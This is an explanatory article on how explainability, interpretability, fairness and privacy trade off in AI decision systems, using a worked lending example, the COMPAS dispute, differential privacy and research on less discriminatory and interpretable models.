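# How explainability, interpretability, fairness and privacy in AI support and obstruct one another

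## What explainability, interpretability, fairness and privacy mean

Explainability, interpretability, fairness and privacy are properties that lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers want from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make or inform decisions about people. Such systems score loan applications, sort job candidates, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and help doctors read scans. Explainability and interpretability concern whether people can understand a system. Fairness concerns how it treats different groups and individuals, and privacy concerns the personal data it learns from and handles.

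Researchers have mostly studied how each of these properties trades off against accuracy, but a system usually needs all of them. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025) surveys how measures meant to improve one property sometimes help and sometimes harm another. These interactions matter in practice under European law, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data and the AI Act requires transparency from systems it classes as high-risk.

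### A lender and its model

An invented lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers. Of these, 9,000 belong to group A, and 80% of them (7,200) repaid. The other 1,000 belong to group B, and 60% of them (600) repaid. Each record lists facts such as income, debts, missed payments and years in the current job, along with whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that separate those who repaid from those who did not. The result is a model, a program that turns the facts about a new applicant into a score, here the estimated chance that she will repay. The lender approves anyone whose score is at least 70%.

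Accuracy is the share of new cases that the model gets right. The cases must be new because a model that had merely memorised its 10,000 training records would score perfectly on them but might do badly on anyone else. So the lender tests the model on another 10,000 borrowers with the same make-up, whose records were not used in training. These records date from a time when the lender approved everyone, so it knows who repaid, even among the people the model refuses. The model approves 6,960 people who repaid and refuses 1,540 who defaulted, so 8,500 of its decisions are correct and its accuracy is 85%. It wrongly approves 660 people who defaulted and wrongly refuses 840 who repaid.

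### Reading a model, and accounting for one

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself works. Suppose the lender's model had three rules: refuse anyone who missed three or more payments in the past year, refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income, and approve everyone else. A loan officer could apply the rules in her head, and a refused applicant could check the result.

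Real models can be this short. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS chose these rules from data on a Florida county by searching for the list that minimised the sum of the error rate and a penalty for length. If the penalty is 0.01 per rule, for example, a rule stays in the list only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

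Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. An unwieldy rule list fails that test, and a compact neural network may come closer to passing it. Lipton also describes two weaker kinds of transparency. In one, each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. In the other, mathematicians understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it converges to one solution.

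Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a model's outputs to a person, often by applying a separate method afterwards. It is needed when the model is a black box. Rudin uses that term both for a function too complicated for any human to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, is a black box because its formula is secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it.

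People commonly explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation cannot match the original everywhere, since a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. An explanation model that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

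### Where authors and standards bodies draw the line

Some researchers use the two words differently. Lipton uses "interpretability" to cover both transparency and after-the-fact ("post-hoc") explanation, and complains that authors call their models interpretable without saying which they mean. Rudin reserves the word for models designed so that people can read them, and prefers to call approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

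*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey drafted in 2019 by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, treats interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and explainability as an active one, involving steps taken to clarify how the model functions. It also defines interpretability as the ability to explain, which somewhat blurs the distinction. Its more lasting point is that explainability depends on the audience, since a breakdown of a score that satisfies a lender's statistician may mean nothing to the applicant.

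The US standards agency NIST distinguishes the two terms differently. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the agency, argues from experimental psychology that an explanation describes the mechanism behind an output, whereas an interpretation gives the output's meaning for the person who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. NIST's voluntary risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), makes the same division, in which explainability concerns "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability concerns "why". On this usage, a loan officer who reads the three-line rule aloud is giving an explanation, and "you owe too much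 for us to lend to you safely" is an interpretation. Rudin, however, would call the rule itself interpretable, and ITI (2022), a technology industry association, assigns the "why" question to explainability.

The newest international text is *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from ISO and IEC, the two organisations that set worldwide technical standards. ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and choose "explainability" as the umbrella term, whereas Lipton chose "interpretability". They define explainability as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour.

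The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification allowed an explanation to give either of two kinds of reason, a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that did affect the decision, while a justification would be sufficient for the decision whether or not it played any part. A company could therefore meet the definition with the kind of account Rudin objects to, one that is plausible but unfaithful to the model.

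An integrative review published in 2023 combined the findings of 42 earlier reviews on explainability, interpretability, fairness and privacy. It found that the four literatures often converged on broad aims such as trustworthiness, transparency and attention to human needs, but concluded that all the terms still need consensus definitions and analysis from several disciplines. The review itself treats explainability as necessary for interpretability, whereas for Rudin an interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Two years later, the ISO/IEC specification described much the same confusion, so the call for definitions had not yet produced agreement. That call applies less to fairness and privacy, where many terms already have exact formulas and the arguments are mostly about which formula, if any, captures what people care about.

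### Three explanations for one refused applicant

Suppose the lender uses a large neural network to score applicants. One applicant has an income of $45,000, debts of $27,000, two missed payments and one year in her job. Her score is 54%, below the threshold of 70%, so the lender refuses her. The lender could explain the refusal in several ways.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output. Starting from the average score of 78%, the lender might report that her debts took off 17 points, her missed payments 9 and her short time in the job 3, while her income added 5, which gives her score of 54%. SHAP, one of the methods that Broniatowski reviews, presents a baseline, a contribution from each input and the final prediction in this way. A program can calculate the contributions by changing one or more inputs at a time and recording how far the score moves.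 Other methods calculate how steeply the score rises or falls as each input changes slightly, or fit a small linear model to the network's outputs for imaginary applicants who resemble the real one. Different methods can give different numbers for the same person.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision: "If your debts had been 6,000 dollars lower, we would have approved the loan." The applicant can act on this, whereas she cannot work out from the attribution of "minus 17 points" how much debt to pay off. But there is usually more than one such change. Clearing the missed payments and 3,000 dollars of debt might also have changed the decision, and somebody has to choose which option to tell her about. Rudin, who also uses a loan as the example, points out that the smallest change may differ from one person to another. An applicant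 with savings could pay off 6,000 dollars far more easily than one without.

An explanation by example points to similar past cases. The lender might tell the applicant that, of the five past borrowers most like her, four defaulted. Doctors reason similarly when they cite case studies to support a treatment. Lipton describes how this works for a neural network. The network converts each person's record into a list of internal numbers while computing its answer, and a program finds the past borrowers whose lists are closest to the applicant's. Because the program compares only these internal numbers, a human reader might see little resemblance between the five borrowers and the applicant.

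### Fairness between groups and between individuals

Most work on fairness starts from a protected attribute, a trait such as sex, race or age that people must not be disadvantaged for. Here the attribute is membership of group A or B. Group fairness compares a statistic across the groups. Ŷ = 1 means the model approves a loan, Y = 1 means the borrower repays it, Y = 0 means she defaults, and G is her group. P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar among the people described after it.

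- Demographic parity (also "statistical parity") is the same rate of favourable decisions in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity is the same rate of favourable decisions among the people in each group who merit one: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equalized odds is equal opportunity plus the same rate of wrongly favourable decisions: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).
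- Predictive parity means that a favourable decision is correct equally often in every group: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

The lender's test batch gives these results:

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Must be equal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 7,020 of 9,000 (78%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | Demographic parity |
| Approved, among those who repay | 6,480 of 7,200 (90%) | 480 of 600 (80%) | Equal opportunity and equalized odds |
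| Approved, among those who default | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | Equalized odds |
| Repaid, among those approved | 6,480 of 7,020 (92%) | 480 of 600 (80%) | Predictive parity |

The model treats defaulters in both groups alike but fails all four measures. How serious that is depends on which measure one considers. Someone who believes that past discrimination caused group B's lower repayment rate will look at the 18-point gap in approvals. A borrower in group B who would have repaid cares about the second row, because her chance of being wrongly refused is 20%, twice that of her counterpart in group A. When groups repay at different rates, no model that approves anyone can satisfy all four measures at once.

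Individual fairness compares people rather than groups and requires that similar people receive similar treatment. One way to write this is |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′), where f(x) and f(x′) are the scores of two applicants, d measures how different the applicants are, and L is a fixed number that limits how much their scores may differ for a given difference between them. If the lender decides that 1,000 dollars of debt may shift a score by at most two percentage points, then two applicants who differ only by that amount cannot receive 54% and 71%. Choosing d is difficult because someone must decide, for example, whether two people with equal incomes and different postcodes are alike.

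Group fairness does not guarantee individual fairness. The lender could reach demographic parity by approving 180 of the 400 refused applicants in group B at random. Approval rates would then be 78% in both groups, but some nearly identical applicants would receive opposite decisions. Causal fairness, another approach in Ferry and colleagues' survey, concerns how a protected attribute influences a decision, for instance by affecting which jobs were open to a person, rather than how groups or individuals compare.

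None of these definitions is official. NIST says standards of fairness are difficult to define because perceptions differ among cultures and applications, and warns that a system with balanced predictions may still shut out people with disabilities. This wording may change because NIST is revising the framework, after the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

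### Privacy as a legal claim and as a measurement

In law, privacy is a claim people have over information about themselves. NIST similarly describes it as norms and practices that protect human autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by giving people freedom from intrusion and a say in what others disclose about them. The GDPR makes some of these protections legal rights. The lender needs a lawful basis for holding an applicant's bank records, has to tell her what it does with them, and must in some circumstances delete them at her request. Regulators and courts judge whether the lender has respected those rights, and they cannot settle the question with a numerical measure.

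Computer scientists also use "privacy" for a measurable property, which is how much an outsider can learn about one person's record from a system's output. A common test is membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a person's record was in its training data. The attacker enters the person's details and checks how confident the model's answer is, since many models are more confident about cases they trained on than about new ones. If the attack succeeds against the lender's model, it reveals that the person once borrowed there. The disclosure would be much worse if the same model had learned from a debt clinic's files. Other attacks try to reconstruct training records, or to recover a model's inputs from its outputs.

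An older protection, k-anonymity, groups records so that each person is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. Ferry and colleagues consider it and its refinements a poor fit for machine learning, and without formal guarantees. The leading approach is now differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. Let D be the lender's 10,000 records, D′ the same records with one person added or removed, and M a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

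P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which the strictest version sets to zero. In that version, ε = 0.1 means that one person's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as probable as it would be without it. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. The budget also limits membership inference. An attacker who starts with even odds that a person is in the data can end up at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1 and 73% sure at ε = 1. At ε = 5 the limit is 99.3%, which is almost no protection. At ε = 0 the result cannot depend on the records, so no one, including an attacker, can learn anything about them from it.

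The protection comes from random noise, scaled to the largest difference one person can make to the result. If the lender publishes the number of defaulters among its borrowers, one person changes the count by at most one, and suitable noise shifts the published figure by about 1 on average at ε = 1 and by about 10 at ε = 0.1. For neural networks the standard method is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every step of training and then adds noise. The guarantee also covers anything later computed from the finished model without going back to the records.

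Legal privacy and measured privacy can differ. A lender that collected its records unlawfully could still train a differentially private model on them, while a lender with signed consent from every borrower could release a model that reveals private information about many of them. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent a model from drawing unwelcome conclusions about someone. If the model has learned that people with heavy debts tend to default, it will apply this to the refused applicant whether or not her own record was in the data.

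### The same answer for everyone

Now suppose the lender discards its model and approves every applicant. This rule is very easy to understand, and it reveals nothing about past borrowers because the lender can adopt it without consulting their records. Both groups have an approval rate of 100%, so demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all hold, and similar people receive the same treatment. Ferry and colleagues use a constant model like this one to show how easy it is to achieve fairness, interpretability and privacy when a model does not have to make useful predictions. The rule still fails predictive parity, because 80% of the approved people in group A repay and only 60% of those in group B, so Ferry and colleagues' description of its fairness as perfect is slightly too generous.

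*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) treats fairness as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same when a protected attribute changes, and privacy as a requirement that it stay nearly the same when one person's record enters or leaves the data. A model that always gives the same answer meets both requirements. The paper treats explainability as a requirement that the output ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. The constant model fails this requirement, even though it is readable.

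Approving everyone is also bad for the lender, because 2,200 of the 10,000 loans end in default, compared with 660 of the 7,620 that the real model grants. Its accuracy is 78%, close to the real model's 85%, but only because most borrowers repay. Refusing everyone would be just as readable and just as private, but its accuracy would be 22% and the lender would make no loans. To tell good risks from bad, the lender has to treat applicants differently based on what it has learned from other people's records. Once it does, its approval rates can differ between groups, its model can leak information from those records, and its rules can become too complicated to follow. Every trade-off among the four values therefore also involves usefulness.

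## Fairness against accuracy, and one fairness measure against another

The lender's model fails all four measures of group fairness, and even a perfectly accurate model would fail one of them. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who repay, 80% of group A and 60% of group B. It would satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but not demographic parity, because the approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. For a model that makes mistakes, as every real one does, predictive parity also conflicts with equalized odds.

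### Equal precision means unequal errors

Predictive parity compares precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, across groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that one equation relates a group's precision, the two approval rates used in equalized odds, and the group's base rate, here the share of its members who repay.

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The number who repay is pN, and if the lender approves a share t of them, it makes t × pN good loans. Let v be the precision. For every v good loans there are 1 − v bad ones, so the lender also approves t × pN × (1 − v)/v defaulters. The group contains (1 − p)N defaulters altogether. Dividing gives f, the share of defaulters who get a loan:

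f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If two groups have the same v and the same t but different base rates, then f has to differ.

Suppose the lender builds a new model that reaches 90% precision and approves 90% of repayers in both groups. In group A, p/(1 − p) is 4, so f = 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 40%. In group B, p/(1 − p) is 1.5, so f = 15%. The model approves 720 of the 1,800 defaulters in group A and 60 of the 400 in group B. Both groups get one bad loan for every nine good ones, but group A has fewer defaulters per repayer than group B, so keeping that ratio means approving a larger share of its defaulters.

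Removing this difference creates another. If the lender raises the share of defaulters it approves in group B to 40%, it approves 160 defaulters and 540 repayers there, and precision for group B drops to 540 out of 700, or about 77%. If it instead lowers that share in group A to 15% and keeps precision at 90%, then by the equation it can approve only 34% of group A's repayers. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates, or if the model never approves a defaulter, because f is then zero in both groups. However, such a model might refuse many people who would have repaid.

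### The same conflict in scores

A lender might hope to avoid the problem by dropping the cut-off and using the scores directly, for example to set interest rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't help. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 70%, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
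- Balance for the positive class: people who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who default have the same average score in both groups.

Scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores are perfect predictions. A short version of the proof uses averages. Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If the base rates differ, the same x and y can satisfy this for both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, so that every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores zero. If the lender's scores are calibrated and repayers average 90% in both groups, defaulters must average 40% in group A and 15%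 in group B, the same figures as before.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The results hold for any way of assigning scores, including a loan officer's judgement.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, the secret risk score that US courts use. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk, and among those who did, they were roughly half as likely to be labelled low-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered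 that a high-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Flores and colleagues separately replied by showing that the scores were well calibrated.

Both sides were factually correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. In the equation, "reoffends" now replaces "repays" and "high-risk" replaces "approved", so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and the share of reoffenders labelled high-risk were the same for both groups, a black defendant who would not reoffend would therefore be about 1.6 times as likely as a white one to be labelled high-risk. COMPAS also labelled a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders high-risk, which widened the gap. Some critics said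 ProPublica had set its cut-off for "high risk" too low, but the imbalance persisted at the higher cut-off they preferred.

The dispute was therefore about which measure should take priority, and there are practical reasons for both. Chouldechova calculated the effect of unequal error rates when a high-risk label brings a longer sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the length the label adds multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates, f. If the label adds two years, and 40% of such people in one group receive it compared with 20% in the other, those in the first group serve almost five months longer on average. Calibration matters to the judge who reads the score. If a score of 60% meant a real risk of 50% for one group and 70% for another, the judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same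 score differently by race, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

The same arithmetic applies to every later model, and some researchers now study the choice between models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) starts from the observation that reoffending is hard to predict, so many models perform about equally well. The one a court happens to use can make a large difference to a group or a single defendant.

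### What demographic parity costs

Demographic parity can conflict with accuracy even when prediction is perfect. To give both groups the same approval rate, a lender that knows exactly who will repay has to approve some defaulters or refuse some repayers. Closing one percentage point of the gap takes 10 errors if the lender approves more people in group B, and 90 if it refuses more people in group A, because group A is nine times as large. The lender makes the fewest errors by approving 200 defaulters in group B, which raises that group's approval rate to 80%. Any model that satisfies demographic parity on these 10,000 people therefore makes at least 200 errors, so its accuracy is at most 98%.

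The lender's real model makes 1,500 errors. If the lender closes the gap by approving 180 refused applicants in group B at random, it makes about 54 more good loans and 126 more bad ones, a net increase of 72 errors. Accuracy falls from 85% to 84.3%, and precision for group B falls from 80% to 68%.

Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors cost a lender more than others. A cut-off of 70% makes financial sense if a default loses seven-thirds as much as a repaid loan earns. On that assumption, the 180 extra approvals cost the lender as much as it earns on 240 repaid loans, or about 4% of its total profit. Choosing the 180 applicants with the highest scores would be cheaper, and if half of them repaid, accuracy would not change. But the lender would be using a lower cut-off for group B, and US law on disparate treatment forbids lending decisions based on characteristics such as race.

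Developers can also change the training data or penalize disparity during training. *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*, by Alves, Bernier and colleagues, reviewed methods of all these kinds and gave the standard view at the time, that reducing bias typically lowers accuracy.

How far that view holds depends on how well the existing model performs. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves a general form of the 98% limit. For any two groups with different base rates, there is a level of performance that no model with equal approval rates can exceed. If the existing model is below that level, some decision rule with equal approval rates does at least as well. The lender's model, at 85%, is far below it, so in principle the lender could redistribute its 1,500 errors to equalise approval rates without adding any more. But the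 proof assumes knowledge of who will repay, so it doesn't show that a model could learn such a rule from an application form.

### Wrong and missing outcomes

All these calculations treat the lender's records of who repaid as correct. Suppose its collections office gave late payers in group A time to catch up but recorded late payers in group B as defaulters, and that 200 of the 400 recorded defaulters in group B eventually paid in full. The true repayment rate is 80% in both groups. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of each group and satisfy every measure, but it would appear to make 200 errors when checked against the lender's records. In this case, the apparent loss of accuracy from demographic parity comes entirely from errors in the labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict.

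The same doubt applies to the COMPAS data, because the recorded outcome is a new arrest. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. In mortgage lending, exclusionary laws and policies kept many people of colour out of the market, so the records contain too few of them. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, cite research suggesting that correcting data to approximate an unbiased world could remove the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but they warn that relabelling past outcomes can be subjective.

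A difference in base rates may also be real but have an unjust cause. If discrimination in hiring has left group B with lower and less steady incomes, more of its members will default, and relabelling them as repayers won't change that. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy is then genuine, though one can still argue that the lender should bear some of the cost. The lender cannot tell from its repayment records alone which situation it is in, but causal models try to distinguish the two.

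Now that the lender no longer approves everyone, it sees outcomes only for the people it approves, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Of the next 10,000 applicants, it might approve 7,620, see 6,960 of them repay, and never learn whether the other 2,380 would have repaid. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 69.6%, if all of those 2,380 would have repaid, to 93.4%, if none would. The lender therefore cannot show from its own records that a fairer model would be less accurate, and a critic cannot easily rule this out.

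In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) worked out what can be proved about the trade-off when some outcomes are missing. They call a model efficient if no other model does at least as well on accuracy for each group and on the gap between groups, and better on at least one of these. Using error rates for accuracy and demographic parity for fairness, they derived a test of whether any pattern of missing outcomes could make the current model efficient. If none could, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The trade-off can be estimated directly from the data if the lender's past decisions depended only on recorded facts and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The work is theoretical so far, with software and applications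 to real data in preparation.

### Equally accurate models that are fairer

Even with correct and complete records, the lender may be able to reduce the gap with little or no loss of accuracy. Many different models, together called a Rashomon set, can perform about equally well on the same task. Retraining on a slightly different sample, or from a different random starting point, can produce an equally accurate model that approves different people.

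Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, asked how much fairer the fairest member of such a set can be. They used three public datasets on credit risk, income and health, with between 1,000 and 184,308 people, and estimated each person's chance of a positive outcome. Changing the decision about someone with a 54% chance reduces the number of correct decisions by only 0.08 on average, because the new decision is right 46% of the time instead of 54%. For someone with a 95% chance, the reduction is 0.9. Their algorithm changes the decisions that reduce accuracy least in each group until the groups' rates match or accuracy has fallen by the maximum allowed.

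On the credit and health data, this removed the whole gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the income data, it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from the Rashomon set were much less fair than the best ones. On the credit data, if a two-point loss of accuracy were allowed, choosing the fairest of about 40 random models would still have cut the gap by 46%. On the health data, random draws from the full set narrowed the gap only a little, and sampling only linear models worked better.

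These figures are upper limits. Dai and colleagues counted every possible assignment of decisions to people as a model, including assignments that no training method would produce, and their algorithm uses group membership to decide whose outcome to change. On the credit data, a random model within two points of the best one reversed 12% of the decisions, and the model that closed the gap reversed decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Such reversals are a drawback for individuals and can also breach individual fairness.

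### Less discriminatory alternatives in law and practice

US law gave companies a reason to look for such models. Under disparate impact doctrine, a claimant first shows that a practice selects groups at different rates. The company can answer that the practice serves a business necessity, but the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the business equally well. If the alternative is a model, researchers call it a less discriminatory algorithm.

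Federal enforcement has since weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation, effective July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In August, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims. Disparate-impact liability remained in force under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws when the Bureau published its rule in April, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Two organisations sued on October 29 to restore the old protections, their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

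The simplest way to search is to retrain a model many times and keep the version with the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues tried this on the income ("Adult") and credit ("German Credit") data. They trained thousands of versions of each model on random resamples of the training records. From batches of up to 100, they picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of people, then tested that version on another set. They repeated the selection 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen version with the average of its batch. Utility is the share of positive cases the model identifies minus a weighted share of its false positives.

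| Data and model | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | Chosen version had the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7* | −1.9* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.6 | 2% |
| German Credit, random forest | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1% |

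*Statistically significant at the 95% level.

The search narrowed the gap on the larger dataset, and for one type of model it also improved utility. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 people and a small initial gap, it produced no reliable improvement. The last column matters for lawsuits because a company that searches in good faith will often reject a version that later turns out to be fairer than the one it chose. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against treating a rejected model as proof of wrongdoing.

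Companies have also objected that a search could go on for ever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop. After training each model, the company calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will beat the best so far, and multiplies it by the most that the gap could still shrink. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points and the chance of beating it is at most 2%, one more model can be expected to narrow it by at most 0.2 points. The company stops when the expected improvement is no longer worth the cost of training another model, and it can show the calculation to a court.

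Hays and colleagues tried the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages, training about 4 million models at an estimated computing cost of $165. The gap between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. Following the rule typically meant training tens of models more than necessary. However, each training set came from a sample of only 3,000 people, while lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more. Models trained on that much data should differ less from one another, so retraining would probably help less.

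Retraining is only one way to search for a fairer model. Samad and colleagues recommend first comparing different families of models, which takes less work than tuning a single one. They also report that, in earlier work on mortgages, a training method called distribution matching reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% with no loss of accuracy. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on accounts from people who work on fair-lending programmes, reports that some firms build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. Search methods vary widely between firms, and participants complained that regulators had never said clearly how to test for disparities.

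Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the fairest model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also proved that a company with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close to the fairest model as it likes. The difficulty of the search is therefore a reasonable excuse for missing a tiny improvement in fairness, but a weak one for missing a large improvement.

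Even with more computing, it is hard to prove in court that an alternative is better. A developer would normally test a model on fresh data, but by the time of a trial both sides have seen all the data there is. Suppose a refused applicant sues the lender and obtains its old training records and its list of recent applicants. Her expert could propose a rule that approves everyone in the old records who repaid and everyone on the recent list. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap on the recent list, but it is useless for deciding about anyone new. A flexible neural network can memorise data in much the same way, and the flaw is harder to see. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to match the original's accuracy on future applicants and have a significantly smaller gap. To decide whether the lender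 did wrong, they would rely on the data the lender had when it built the model. Otherwise the expert could use hindsight to choose between two models that had looked identical at the time.

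## What a simple, readable model costs in accuracy and fairness

The searches for fairer models in the previous section put no limit on how complicated a model could be. A lender that has to explain every refusal might want to set one, for instance at most three rules. This limit may make the model less accurate and can also change how it treats group B.

### Size as a stand-in for interpretability

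It is hard to measure how well people can follow a model without testing it on them, so researchers usually measure its size, such as the number of rules in a list, the number of facts it uses about each person, or the depth of a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision, and its depth is the largest number of questions anyone has to answer. Small models are easier to step through, so they are more likely to pass Lipton's test of simulatability. But Ferry and colleagues point out that nobody has defined a reasonable size, and that it varies with the context.

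It is also hard to compare the sizes of different types of model. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, proposed a common measure called decision complexity, the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction about a new person. They calculated it for models of the COMPAS data and also rated how easily a person could simulate each one:

| Type of model | Decision complexity | Ease of simulation |
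|---|---|---|
| Full tree of depth 2 | 7 | High |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | 6 | Medium-high |
| Tree grown by the standard method | 779 | Medium |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 700 | Low |
| Random forest (100 trees combined) | 59,126 | Low |

The count and the ratings do not always match. The neural network needs fewer parameters than the standard tree, but a person cannot trace its calculations the way they can trace a path through the tree. Size also doesn't reflect what the inputs mean. A list of three rules is unreadable if one refers to "component 4 above 0.7".

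### The dispute over accuracy

Suppose the lender's algorithm picks, from all possible models, the one with the fewest errors on the 10,000 training records. If the lender then allows only three-rule lists, the algorithm has to choose from a subset of those models. The best model in the subset can match the original choice but not beat it, so the best attainable training accuracy stays the same or falls. Ferry and colleagues make this argument and add that fairness constraints also shrink the set of allowed models.

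However, the lender cares about accuracy on new applicants. Limiting a model's size makes it harder for the model to memorise its training records, so accuracy on new applicants can rise even while training accuracy falls.

Rudin argues that for many problems the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and prior offences, complicated models often do no better than simple ones. Rudin's main example is the short rule list for predicting arrests in Florida, which is about as accurate as COMPAS. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022), which Rudin co-wrote, compared readable models with black boxes on records from Florida and Kentucky. Several of the readable models predicted reoffending about as well as the black boxes.

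Rudin also argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains some readable models. Developers can now examine part of that set directly, because *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) produced the first complete lists of near-optimal small trees for real datasets.

Recidivism is a favourable case for this view, because reoffending is so hard to predict that a complicated model predicts it little better than a simple one. The result doesn't apply to medical scans, where a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short list of rules about pixels would be useless.

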